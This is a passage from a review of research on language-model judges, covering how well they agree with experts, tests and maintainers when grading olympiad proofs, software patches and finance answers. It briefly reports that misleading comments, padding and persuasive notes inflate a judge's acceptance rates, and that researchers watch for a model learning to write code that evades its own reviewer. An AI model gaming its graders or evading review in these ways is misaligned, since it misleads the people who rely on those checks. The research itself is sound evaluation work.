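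### Errors planted in correct solutions

When models write the flawed proofs, researchers can't control which errors appear. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead added errors to correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. They chose a target mark for each new version, then introduced errors that would lower the score to that mark under the marking scheme, such as imprecise notation or a lemma used without justification. This produced 48 solutions.

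Two experts who graded the 48 solutions gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa was 0.76, higher than any model's. The study covers 20 models and reports results on these solutions for 14. All 14 had a kappa below 0.70 when given a reference solution and marking scheme, and the highest kappa was 0.53 when they were given neither.

On average, the two documents raised kappa by only 0.06, far less than in Mahdavi and colleagues' tests. Two smaller models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with the documents because they often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up. The planted errors may also make a reference less useful. Each flawed solution is an altered copy of a correct one, so a judge comparing the two will find them nearly identical and may miss the altered line.

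Planted errors test whether a judge notices a specific flaw, but they may differ from the errors that models make on their own. The sample also has only six problems, so the exact gap between the experts and the best judges is uncertain.

### Choosing a mark with a bandit

Ospanov and colleagues also propose a grading method, MABGrader, based on the multi-armed bandit problem. In that problem, a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between testing several slot machines with unknown payouts and using the one that seems best. In MABGrader, each machine corresponds to one of the eight possible marks.

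The language model first writes a justification for every mark from 0 to 7. It then acts as a referee and rates how fair one of the justifications is, from 1 to 5. The program rescales this rating to a reward between 0 and 1. After the referee has rated each justification once, the program repeatedly chooses the mark with the highest value of

average reward + c √(2 ln t / N)

and has the referee rate its justification again. Here t is the number of the current round and N is how often the referee has already rated that mark. The second term is larger for marks with few ratings, so a mark that had one unlucky rating gets another chance. The constant c sets how much this matters, and the main tests used c = 0.25 and 16 rounds.

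Suppose that after the first eight ratings, a mark of 6 has the highest reward, 1, and a mark of 2 has the next highest, 0.75. The program has the referee rate the 6 again in round 9, and the reward is only 0.25. The average for 6 drops to 0.625, and its total in round 10 is about 1.00. The total for 2 is 0.75 + 0.54 = 1.29, so the program has the referee rate the 2 next. The program therefore spends most of its later rounds on the marks that could still come out highest.

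The table compares the bandit with a majority vote of 16 ordinary gradings that used ProofGrader's prompt. The figures are weighted kappas, which measure agreement with the human marks. Every judge had both documents.

| Model | Majority vote | Bandit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The method helped three of the four models but not the best one, and none matched the experts' 0.76. Much of the gain seems to come from reducing leniency. Gemini 3 Pro marked 1.33 points too high under the majority vote and 0.34 too high with the bandit, perhaps because it had to consider the case for low marks that it would otherwise rarely give. Qwen went from 1.89 points too high to 0.98 too low. Some of the improvement may be luck, since Ospanov and colleagues chose c after comparing several values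 and the test has only 48 solutions. The method can't be used on problems without both a reference solution and a marking scheme.

Training a judge can also improve it. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in many more solutions and trained Qwen3.5-27B to grade them, which raised Qwen's kappa from 0.36 to 0.47. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on their human labels and raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%. Both judges were tested on the same kind of proofs they were trained on, and Dekoninck and colleagues found that theirs did less well on other kinds.

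### Lenient on fluent gaps, harsh on unusual routes

Judges are usually too lenient with proofs written by models, but the direction of the error depends on the subject. On QEDBench's scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high. These proofs often have to construct an object with certain properties, and a confident description can hide that the object lacks one. In complex analysis, Grok 4 scored proofs 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept standard steps without seeing them written out, while some judges do not.

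Judges can also be too harsh when a proof takes an unexpected route. Luong and colleagues describe a geometry solution that was unlike the reference. Its main lemma was false as stated because it left out a necessary condition, that a certain segment has a fixed slope. The human grader gave the solution 6 out of 7 because the condition was easy to supply and the rest of the proof was complete. The judge found a real error but overestimated how much it mattered, and gave the solution 0.

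*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found the same kind of harshness in the grading of student work. It compared teaching assistants with a grader built on OpenAI's o3-mini, using 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. Graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same rubric item for solution quality 87% of the time, while o3-mini matched the graduate assistants 67% of the time. On the last part, which built on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed 93% of the time and o3-mini matched them 33% of the time. o3-mini often spotted real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the assistants did. It also took marks off when students left out steps the course allowed them to skip or used a different approach from the instructor's.

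Differences in writing style may explain why judges grade students harshly and models leniently. Models tend to write out their steps in polished prose even when a step is wrong, while students leave things out. A judge that rewards explicit, conventional writing would therefore overrate models and underrate students. The studies also used different judges and questions, so this explanation remains untested.

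Length can also affect agreement, but not in a simple way. In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and three experts grade proofs for 11 graduate problems in graph theory. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was told to reason step by step, its answers averaged 7,611 words. GPT-4o accepted none of them, while the experts accepted 18% on average. Nader and colleagues attribute this to the length. But without the instruction, the answers still averaged almost 4,000 words, and GPT-4o accepted 36% of them, compared with 21% for the experts. With only 11 problems, a single proof changes GPT-4o's acceptance rate by nine percentage points.

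### Judges compared with a second mathematician

| Study | Measure | Two experts | Judge and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | same verdict | 90.4% | 89.3% (GPT-5) |
| Nader and colleagues | Cohen's kappa, ordinary prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 (GPT-4o) |
| Mahinpei and colleagues | same rubric item | 87% | 67% (o3-mini) |
| Ma and colleagues | within one point of seven | 87.5% | 76.5% (o3, both documents) |
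| Ospanov and colleagues | weighted kappa | 0.76 | below 0.70 (14 models) |

A language-model judge did about as well as a second expert only in the Open Proof Corpus, which used accept-or-reject verdicts, clear grading rules and mostly high-school contest problems. In the two studies that used the 0–7 scale, judges did worse than a second expert even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Ma and colleagues' comparison favours the judge, because they scored o3 against the marks the experts had settled on.

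Experts themselves are less reliable when they grade research mathematics. *IMProofBench* (2025) had several mathematicians grade answers to 43 research-level questions for overall progress, on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same mark in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point in 89.6%. Sometimes the second grader marked a solution as wrong without knowing that a theorem it cited existed and applied. A judge that knew the theorem and correctly accepted the solution would have disagreed with that grader.

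### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant removes the need to find a qualified grader. In Lean, the most prominent one, a person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules of logic, so elegant wording has no effect. Lean reports any placeholder the author used to fill a gap, and a user can list every axiom the proof relies on. Unless the kernel has a bug, a proof that passes with only the standard axioms establishes the theorem as written. Lean's false-positive rate is therefore close to zero, while GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of flawed university proofs.

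Lean doesn't check whether the formal theorem matches what its author meant. Its kernel would reject o3's argument that 5x is the only solution to the g(g(x)) problem, because the argument doesn't rule out every curved function. But if someone had formalized the problem as "g(x) = 5x satisfies the conditions", the same argument would pass and would prove much less than the problem requires. Lean's conventions can also mislead a reader. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in its natural numbers. A mathematician still has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, but can skip the proof, which is usually far longer.

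The main difficulty with formal checking is translation. Ma and colleagues describe automatic translation of ordinary proofs into formal language as brittle, and in 2025 models were much better at writing ordinary proofs than formal ones. In Dekoninck and colleagues' comparison on university competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of a sample in plain language, while the best openly available formal prover solved under 19% of the full set. Since then, AI systems have produced formal proofs of research results.

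Lean can also check a result that has no answer key, such as a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture says that one can get from any corner of a high-dimensional polyhedron to any other by following a number of edges that never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the polyhedron's dimension and number of faces. A model judge grading a disproof would have neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme, and few mathematicians could check such a proof quickly. With Lean, mathematicians can concentrate on whether the formal theorem matches the conjecture. For instance, a disproof must rule out every polynomial bound, so a theorem that ruled out only quadratic bounds would leave the conjecture open.

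Lean rejects a proof with one small gap just as it rejects nonsense, so it can't give partial credit. A failed translation into Lean also doesn't show that the original argument was wrong. A developer who wants to grade students' work or reward a half-finished proof still needs an expert or a model judge.

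## Agreement with tests and programmers on code

For most software, the closest equivalent of Lean is a set of tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the output, so confident comments in the code can't affect the result, but tests miss faults that appear only on other inputs. A developer can check a code judge by comparing its verdicts with the results of tests hidden from the program's author or with the verdicts of experienced programmers, though these two standards often disagree.

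### Where tests and reviewers go wrong

Suppose a task asks for the second-largest value in a list, and a program sorts the list and returns the second item from the end. It gives the right answer for [3, 1, 2]. For [5, 5, 3] it returns 5, although the person who set the task may have wanted 3. Tests without repeated values would miss this. Tests that require 3 would catch it, but they would be unfair if the instructions didn't say how to treat repeated values. A maintainer, someone who looks after a project's code, might reject even a program that returns 3, because the project already has a function that does this.

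SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from issues that developers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, some of the benchmark's tests fail before the project's own fix and pass afterwards, and others pass both before and after. A model's patch (its proposed change to the code) must pass both kinds, so it has to fix the fault without breaking anything else that the tests cover.

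A patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) attributes this to code that the tests never run, and to tests that run the right code but accept a superficially correct result. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 36.4% of the patches that were certainly wrong had made faulty additional changes to the program's behaviour. Tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others passed incomplete fixes.

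In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR compared test results with maintainers' judgments of pull requests (PRs), which are proposed code changes. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Many of these ignored the project's coding conventions, but others didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests had missed real faults. The maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one.

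The "half" is already adjusted for strict reviewing. The maintainers also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. On average the maintainers rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to acceptable, so they were often objecting to final details on which reviewers differ. A judge that reproduced every original merge decision would still have disagreed with these maintainers on about a third of the human patches.

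The review was harsher than a real one in that the models could not respond to comments, whereas human contributors can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write more acceptable code.

### Judges compared with tests

Early benchmarks asked models to judge short programs by reading them. *CodeJudge-Eval* (2024) tested 12 models and found that a model that could write a correct program for a task could not always judge other programs for the same task. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made judging harder by using stronger models to write the code. It has 5,352 pairs of responses to programming-contest problems, with one response in each pair that passed verification and one that failed. The judge had to pick the correct response without running any code.

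Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average accuracy of 82%, where guessing would give 50%. Models that don't reason at length before answering scored below 60%, including some with 70 billion parameters and special training as judges. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller reasoning model, reached 66%. On the hardest pairs, most judges scored close to 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62% to 69%. But Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many leading judges got a pair wrong, so low scores on those pairs partly result from that definition.

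In another test, the judge compared a correct solution with each of the wrong ones for the same problem, and succeeded only if it picked the correct one every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 82% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the solutions, but in 42% when it had written them itself. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate also fell between the same two sets, from 73% to 44%. Gemini's rate therefore probably fell because it wrote better code than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made its mistakes harder to spot, rather than because it has particular trouble judging its own work.

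Choosing from a pair is also easier than judging one program, because the judge knows that one of the two is right. When ten models scored each solution separately from 1 to 5, roughly half of the pairs received tied scores.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested newer judges on single patches for real software. The patches came from 35 versions of a coding agent, a program that lets a language model work on a repository. They covered 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had screened for fair tests. The judges saw the issue and the patch but not the rest of the code. The table gives the median across the 35 versions, with the range in brackets.

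| Judge | Failed patches accepted | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% (9.5–90.0%) | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% (7.5–95.0%) | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% (2.0–69.0%) | 22.2% |

Suppose 70 of an agent's 100 patches are correct. At these median rates, GPT-5 mini would accept about 61 of the 70 correct patches and 20 of the 30 incorrect ones. Keeping only the accepted patches would raise the share that are correct from 70% to 75%, and using GPT-6 Sol as the judge instead would raise it to 82%.

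The wide ranges are more worrying than the medians, because the false-positive rate rose with the agent's ability. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands. The judges also did worse on harder issues. Their acceptance rate for failed patches was 38 to 48 points higher when no other agent had solved the issue than when all of them had.

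Some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the tests. Li had GPT-5.5 examine a sample of the disputed patches alongside the maintainers' fix and the tests, without telling it the test results. It disagreed with the tests on 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted, and on 49% of the passing patches that most judges had rejected. Adjusting for these disputes lowered the average false-positive rates by only 2 to 4 points, so test errors explain little of the judges' leniency. GPT-5.5 could make the same mistakes as the judges, though, and no engineer has checked its verdicts. Still, the 49% figure suggests that many passing patches that a judge rejects have something wrong with them, as METR's maintainers also found.

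These judges can still rank agents that differ widely. Their rankings of the 35 agents had a Kendall's tau of 0.71 to 0.79 with the ranking by tests, meaning they put roughly 86% to 90% of pairs in the same order. They are less reliable for deciding whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. With more reasoning effort and a changed set-up, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.4 points lower on the tests, well within the margin of error. GPT-5 mini judged it 8.0 points better and GPT-6 Sol 9.6 points better, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

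Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version made it less accurate in 59 of 60 comparisons and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Fiedler found the same failure on multiple-choice questions.

### What misleads a judge that only reads

Programs contain a good deal of text that doesn't affect what they do, such as comments and variable names. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) altered only this kind of text in 2,000 programs that people had submitted to beginners' contests, half of them wrong. The table shows how often two judges accepted the Python programs.

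| Alteration | GPT-4o: correct / wrong accepted | Llama 3.1 70B: correct / wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 37% | 49% / 17% |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 92% / 49% | 83% / 42% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 61% / 18% | 25% / 7% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87% / 45% | 50% / 18% |

For GPT-4o, the alterations mostly changed how lenient the judge was. J fell from 0.48 to about 0.43 in all three cases, a small drop compared with the changes in acceptance rate. If every program carried the "correct code" comment, the judge would still separate correct programs from incorrect ones almost as well as it did without the comment. But a model that added the comment when its competitors didn't would get an unearned advantage.

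Longer code had a similar effect. When Moon and colleagues added eight unused functions to Python programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance rate rose from 37% to 53% for wrong programs and from 80% to 89% for correct ones. Random variable names of two or more letters also raised its acceptance rate, and longer names raised it further, though people would probably find such names harder to follow.

Text outside the program can also change a judge's verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added notes about pairs of solutions to the prompt without changing the solutions themselves. A GPT-based judge's accuracy at judging test cases fell from 77% to 63% when a note praised one response for its formatting and trivia. Swapping the order of the two solutions also changed accuracy, by up to 14 points for some judges in CodeJudgeBench, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly steady.

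Removing all comments before judging would keep misleading ones from influencing the judge. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, this lowered average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%, while showing the judge the model's whole response, including its explanation, gave 71.4%. Ordinary comments evidently help a little. Protection against misleading comments would be worth losing one point of accuracy, at least where a model has an incentive to write them.

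Newer judges may be harder to sway. In a randomized experiment covering 2,100 patches, Li showed the judges either the patch alone or with the agent's closing message, which normally describes the agent's work. Including the message changed the acceptance rate for failed patches by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and no change was distinguishable from zero. However, the agents had not written these messages to persuade a judge.

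### Judges compared with programmers

The best direct evidence on programmers' preferences comes from people choosing code for their own work. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) collected such choices between two models' suggestions and had 13 judges predict them. The human baseline is the majority vote of other people who judged 30 of the examples in each setting.

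| Setting | Best judge | Other people's majority |
|---|---|---|
| Completing code as the user types | 68% | 83% |
| Editing code on instruction | 56% | 67% |
| Answering in a chat | 67% | 70% |

The judges' figures exclude every pair on which swapping the order changed the verdict, which makes the judges look more reliable. The human figures are based on only 30 examples and have margins of error of about 13 to 17 points, so the gap in chat could easily be due to chance. The judges included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but nothing newer.

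Mittal and colleagues also found that judges and developers weighed some qualities differently. In chats, the judges favoured longer explanations and the developers shorter ones. In code completion, the judges put more weight than the developers did on whether the code worked and less on whether it was clear. A judge given only part of the project has to infer the team's conventions and what comes next, which the developer already knows.

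Agreement is higher when the judge has specific criteria. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether models can replicate AI research papers, and uses a judge to mark each attempt against a detailed rubric. To check the judge, the researchers marked partial replications of five papers by hand, one criterion at a time. Measured against those marks, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 as the judge, at a cost of $66 per paper. Five papers provide little evidence of how the judge would do on a different kind of research.

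*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had experts correct a model-written rubric once for each bug, and the judge could then reuse it on every patch for that bug. The judge's kappa with the human raters was 0.57 over 115 patches, and 0.75 on the 70% of patches where the raters were unanimous. The human label was also a rejection for 94% of the patches the judge rejected, so the judge is a useful filter for patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug.

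A reference solution can make a judge too strict. In *LMR-BENCH* (2025), agents rewrote code from language-modelling papers, and a judge compared the result with the original. The judge agreed with four human annotators more than 70% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected code that the annotators accepted, often because the code differed from the reference even though it was correct. The paper suggests that the annotators were rather generous, so the judge may have been right in some of these cases.

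Judges can be very accurate when the reference leaves little room for alternatives. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a judge to decide whether a reported security flaw matched a known one. Two doctoral students in security agreed with each other on all 50 sampled reports. The judge agreed with them on 48 and wrongly rejected the other two. The researchers then checked every report the judge had accepted in the study and found one wrong acceptance. As in the Korean fire-safety study, someone else had already done the expert work of finding the answer.

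### Letting the judge run the code

A judge given only a patch can't look up what the surrounding functions do. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code. Based on human ratings of its review comments on recent patches to open-source projects, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it was given only the patch. Training the model specifically for code review improved its reviews further.

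OpenAI then used such a reviewer on its own code, and authors changed the code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This share is only a rough measure of accuracy, because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on an unnecessary one. It was 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent and 53% for those written by people. In a separate test on known bugs, reducing the reviewer's reasoning budget lowered its performance more on model-written code than on human-written code. The reviewer and the coding agent use the same underlying model, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model has learned to write code that evades its own review.

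Asking a judge to write tests helps only if something runs them. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases and then grade the program without executing it. Average accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. The judge rejected somewhat more wrong programs, but it accepted only 64% of correct ones, down from 80%, perhaps because it made mistakes when working out what each program would print. However, the misleading alterations had less effect when the judge wrote tests first.

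Running the tests removes that source of error, but the tests themselves may be poor. In *R2E-Gym* (2025), a model wrote tests to help pick the best of several patches. Many of the tests couldn't separate right patches from wrong ones. For a small share of problems, up to 10% of the tests were harmful, because they passed wrong patches and failed right ones. The agent's stated reasoning could mislead judges that only read and didn't run tests. A developer who uses both methods can treat a disagreement between them as a reason to look more closely.

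*SWE-ABS* describes a way to strengthen tests. A program first traces which parts of the code the correct reference patch affects, and a model writes tests that run those parts. The model then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass all the existing tests, and adds tests until those patches fail. The added tests mustn't depend on details of the reference patch, or they would reject other correct solutions.

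According to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), executing code requires setting up a working environment for each task, while a judge that only reads the code avoids this work but can be less reliable. As a compromise, the judge in *Dockerless* (2026) searches the repository with tools before scoring a patch but doesn't need an environment to run the project.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, model agents and engineers both reviewed 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. The agents could inspect the repository and run its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers reviewed each task separately. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, while the engineers found 249. The largest disagreement was over tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according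 to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents and researcher.

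## Testing a judge on problems it cannot solve

An overall agreement rate combines problems the judge could have solved with problems it could not. If grading a problem requires being able to solve it, the judge's verdicts should be much worse on the second group, but the overall rate won't show the difference. A developer can test for this by having the judge attempt the problems itself, then comparing its agreement rate on those it solved with its rate on those it failed.

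### Splitting the problems

The developer first gives the judge each problem without a candidate answer and compares its solutions with expert-verified answers. The judge should have the same tools and reasoning budget it will have when grading. One attempt is not enough, because a model may solve a problem on some tries and fail on others, or guess the right option on a multiple-choice question. With eight attempts, the developer could count a problem as solved if at least seven succeed and as unsolved if at most one does, and report the rest separately. The judge then grades other models' answers to the solved and unsolved problems, and the developer compares its true-positive and false-positive rates between the two groups.

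Wrong answers are usually more common on problems the judge cannot solve, which can distort the comparison with problems it can. The judge in the earlier worked example agreed with experts on 86% of one model's answers and 59% of another's, although its two error rates were the same for both. If the mix of right and wrong answers differed as much between solved and unsolved problems, agreement would be 27 points lower on the unsolved ones even if being unable to solve a problem had no effect on the judge's error rates. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by sampling 64 answers to each problem from every model and having the judges grade eight of them, four right and four wrong where possible.

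*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the mix can matter. Each judge saw two answers to a mathematics problem and had to decide whether both were right, only the first, only the second, or neither. The table compares school word problems from the GSM8K dataset with harder contest problems from the MATH dataset.

| Judge | All pairs: school / contest | Exactly one right answer: school / contest |
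|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% / 61% | 78% / 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85% / 58% | 64% / 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89% / 62% | 77% / 80% |

The judges' lower accuracy on contest problems, shown in the first column of figures, seems to come at least partly from the mix of answers they were given. They were right more than 95% of the time when both answers were right and did worst when both were wrong, which happens more often on contest problems. On pairs with exactly one right answer, the drop from school to contest problems shrinks to 6 points for Llama and disappears for the two Qwen models. This weakens the evidence for Stephan and colleagues' conclusion that difficult problems are difficult to judge, but the comparison is also imperfect, because the school problems on which two models disagree are probably the harder ones.

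Even with a balanced mix, the problems a judge cannot solve tend to be ones that others cannot solve either. They may be ambiguous or need long answers that are tiring to follow, and a judge could grade them badly for those reasons rather than because it cannot solve them. One way to check is to find a second judge of similar ability that solves different problems, and see whether each grades best on the problems it can solve. A simpler way is to repeat the grading with a correct reference answer in the prompt. This gives the judge the solution without making the answers shorter or the question less ambiguous, so if grading recovers, the missing solution was the main cause.

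The judge and the policy may also make the same mistake. *JudgeBench* includes a question about the capacity of a noisy communication channel. The noise has a power of 1 and the total output power may not exceed 2, so the signal's power can be at most 1 and the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits. A wrong answer in the benchmark comes from using 2 as the signal's power, which gives ½ log₂(1 + 2) ≈ 0.79 bits. A judge that misreads the question the same way will accept 0.79 and reject 0.5.

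A simplified judge makes the effect clear. Suppose it grades only by solving the problem and checking whether the policy's answer matches its own. If it solves the problem with probability s, and a wrong answer from the policy matches a wrong answer of its own with probability m, then

true-positive rate = s

false-positive rate = (1 − s) × m

On a problem this judge never solves, s is 0, so it rejects every right answer and accepts a fraction m of the wrong ones, which is worse than guessing. The fraction m is probably largest when the judge and the policy are the same model or closely related models. A developer should therefore test the judge on answers from several models and record how often a wrong answer matches the judge's own.

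### Finance questions with four kinds of reference

Krumdick and colleagues ran a similar test in *No Free Labels* (revised April 2026). They combined their 160 finance questions with 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, whose faulty reference answers they had corrected. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses. Financial professionals marked the finance responses. The annotators had a correct reference answer and could look things up, but not with a chatbot, and they marked any response with an error as wrong. All three gave the same definite verdict on 54% of responses. The researchers dropped another 14% that had no clear majority, which probably made the model judges look somewhat better than they were.

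Five of the six models then served as judges. In the main test, a judge saw one right and one wrong response to the same question and had to pick the right one, so every question had the same mix of right and wrong responses. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and an inconsistent choice counted as a tie. A question counted as solved if the annotators had accepted the judge's own response to it. The table shows the agreement between judge and annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, when the judge had no reference, its own response as the reference, or a correct reference written by a human.

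| Judge | Solved: none | Solved: own | Solved: human | Unsolved: none | Unsolved: own | Unsolved: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

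When GPT-4o judged with its own response as the reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had solved and 0.16 on those it had not. If it never declared a tie, it picked the right response 93% of the time on solved questions and 58% on unsolved ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The reference was wrong on every unsolved question, since the annotators had rejected it, and GPT-4o did better on those questions with no reference. Shared mistakes probably made the drop larger, because GPT-4o's own responses were among those it graded. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own responses more often than other models' responses, especially when they had their own reference or none.

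A human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa on unsolved questions from 0.30 to 0.83. It also cut the gap in kappa between solved and unsolved questions from 0.48 to 0.09 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.01 for Llama. If these judges had struggled mainly because the unsolved questions were ambiguous or the responses were hard to read, the reference should have helped far less. Yi's gap, however, stayed at about 0.2, so a weak enough judge seems to have trouble even comparing a hard answer with a correct one.

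The judges also graded responses one at a time, where the mix was not balanced. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was again much lower on unsolved questions (0.16) than on solved ones (0.46). With a human reference, its kappa was higher on unsolved questions (0.81) than on solved ones (0.59). This does not necessarily mean that GPT-4o graded the unsolved questions better, because a judge that mostly errs by rejecting right answers would produce the same pattern if right answers were more common among the solved questions.

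With a human reference, the small Qwen 2.5 7B graded single responses more reliably than the much larger GPT-4o did without one. Qwen's kappa was 0.54 on the questions it had solved and 0.56 on those it had not, both higher than either of GPT-4o's. Yet when the models answered the finance questions themselves, Qwen got 46% right and GPT-4o got 68%.

To test the effect of wrong references, the researchers had people edit the correct ones so that the final answer became false but the style stayed the same. They compared the edited references with other references on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly.

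| Reference | Kappa across the five judges |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, checked by people | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

The wrong references led judges to reject right answers, so judges graded worse with a plausible but false reference than with none. Occasionally a judge detected the error and graded correctly despite the reference. More often, a judge that accepted an answer despite a wrong reference had made a mistake, such as treating the two as matching. The margins of error for the first two rows overlap, which suggests that who wrote a reference matters much less than whether it is correct. Experts could therefore save time by checking model-written answers instead of writing their own.

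All five judges date from 2024. Current models would presumably solve most of these questions, so a developer testing a current judge would need harder questions to have a group that the judge cannot solve.

### Evidence that solving limits judging

Several researchers suspected the link earlier. *JudgeBench* rests on the premise that if a model struggles to answer a question, it will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers sampled several answers from GPT-4o to each question and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This yielded the 350 pairs on which GPT-4o did little better than chance. Because one model wrote both answers in each pair, differences in style between models could not reveal the right one. But the benchmark has no comparison group of questions that GPT-4o solves reliably, so GPT-4o's low score is consistent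 with the premise but does not establish it.

*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) compares judges on easy and hard questions. Its benchmark, KUDGE, pairs a right answer with a wrong one for easy questions (school and college level, from MMLU) and hard ones (graduate science, from GPQA). In English, Llama 3.1 405B picked the right answer in 83% of the easy pairs and 65% of the hard ones, and no judge passed 70% on the hard pairs in either English or Korean. Four reward models, which output a score without reasoning first, averaged 73% to 81% on the easy pairs but only 10% to 27% on the hard ones, where guessing would score 50%, so they consistently preferred the wrong answer on hard questions.

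However, a model with 7.8 billion parameters wrote the answers to the easy questions, while GPT-4o wrote the answers to the hard ones. A wrong answer from GPT-4o is likely to be more persuasive, so the difficulty of the questions can't fully explain the worse results on the hard pairs.

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well several models solved a set of questions and how well they chose between a right and a wrong answer to each. Models that solved more questions also judged better, and models with similar solving ability judged about equally well. When the prompt included the correct answer, all the models chose correctly about 95% of the time, whatever their solving ability.

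In the same study, judges made mistakes even on questions they had solved, picking the wrong answer in 14.9% to 35.2% of those pairs, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues attribute this to models solving problems less well while grading than when solving is their only task. That fits the earlier finding that wrong answers in the prompt misled GPT-4 on elementary problems it could solve. Some of the mistakes may instead come from questions the models had answered correctly by guessing. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test, Qwen 2.5 7B misjudged 44.5% of the pairs from questions it had "solved", close to the 50% expected by chance, and it probably didn't know the answer to many of them. Training a judge to commit to its own answer before grading narrowed the gap between solving and judging.

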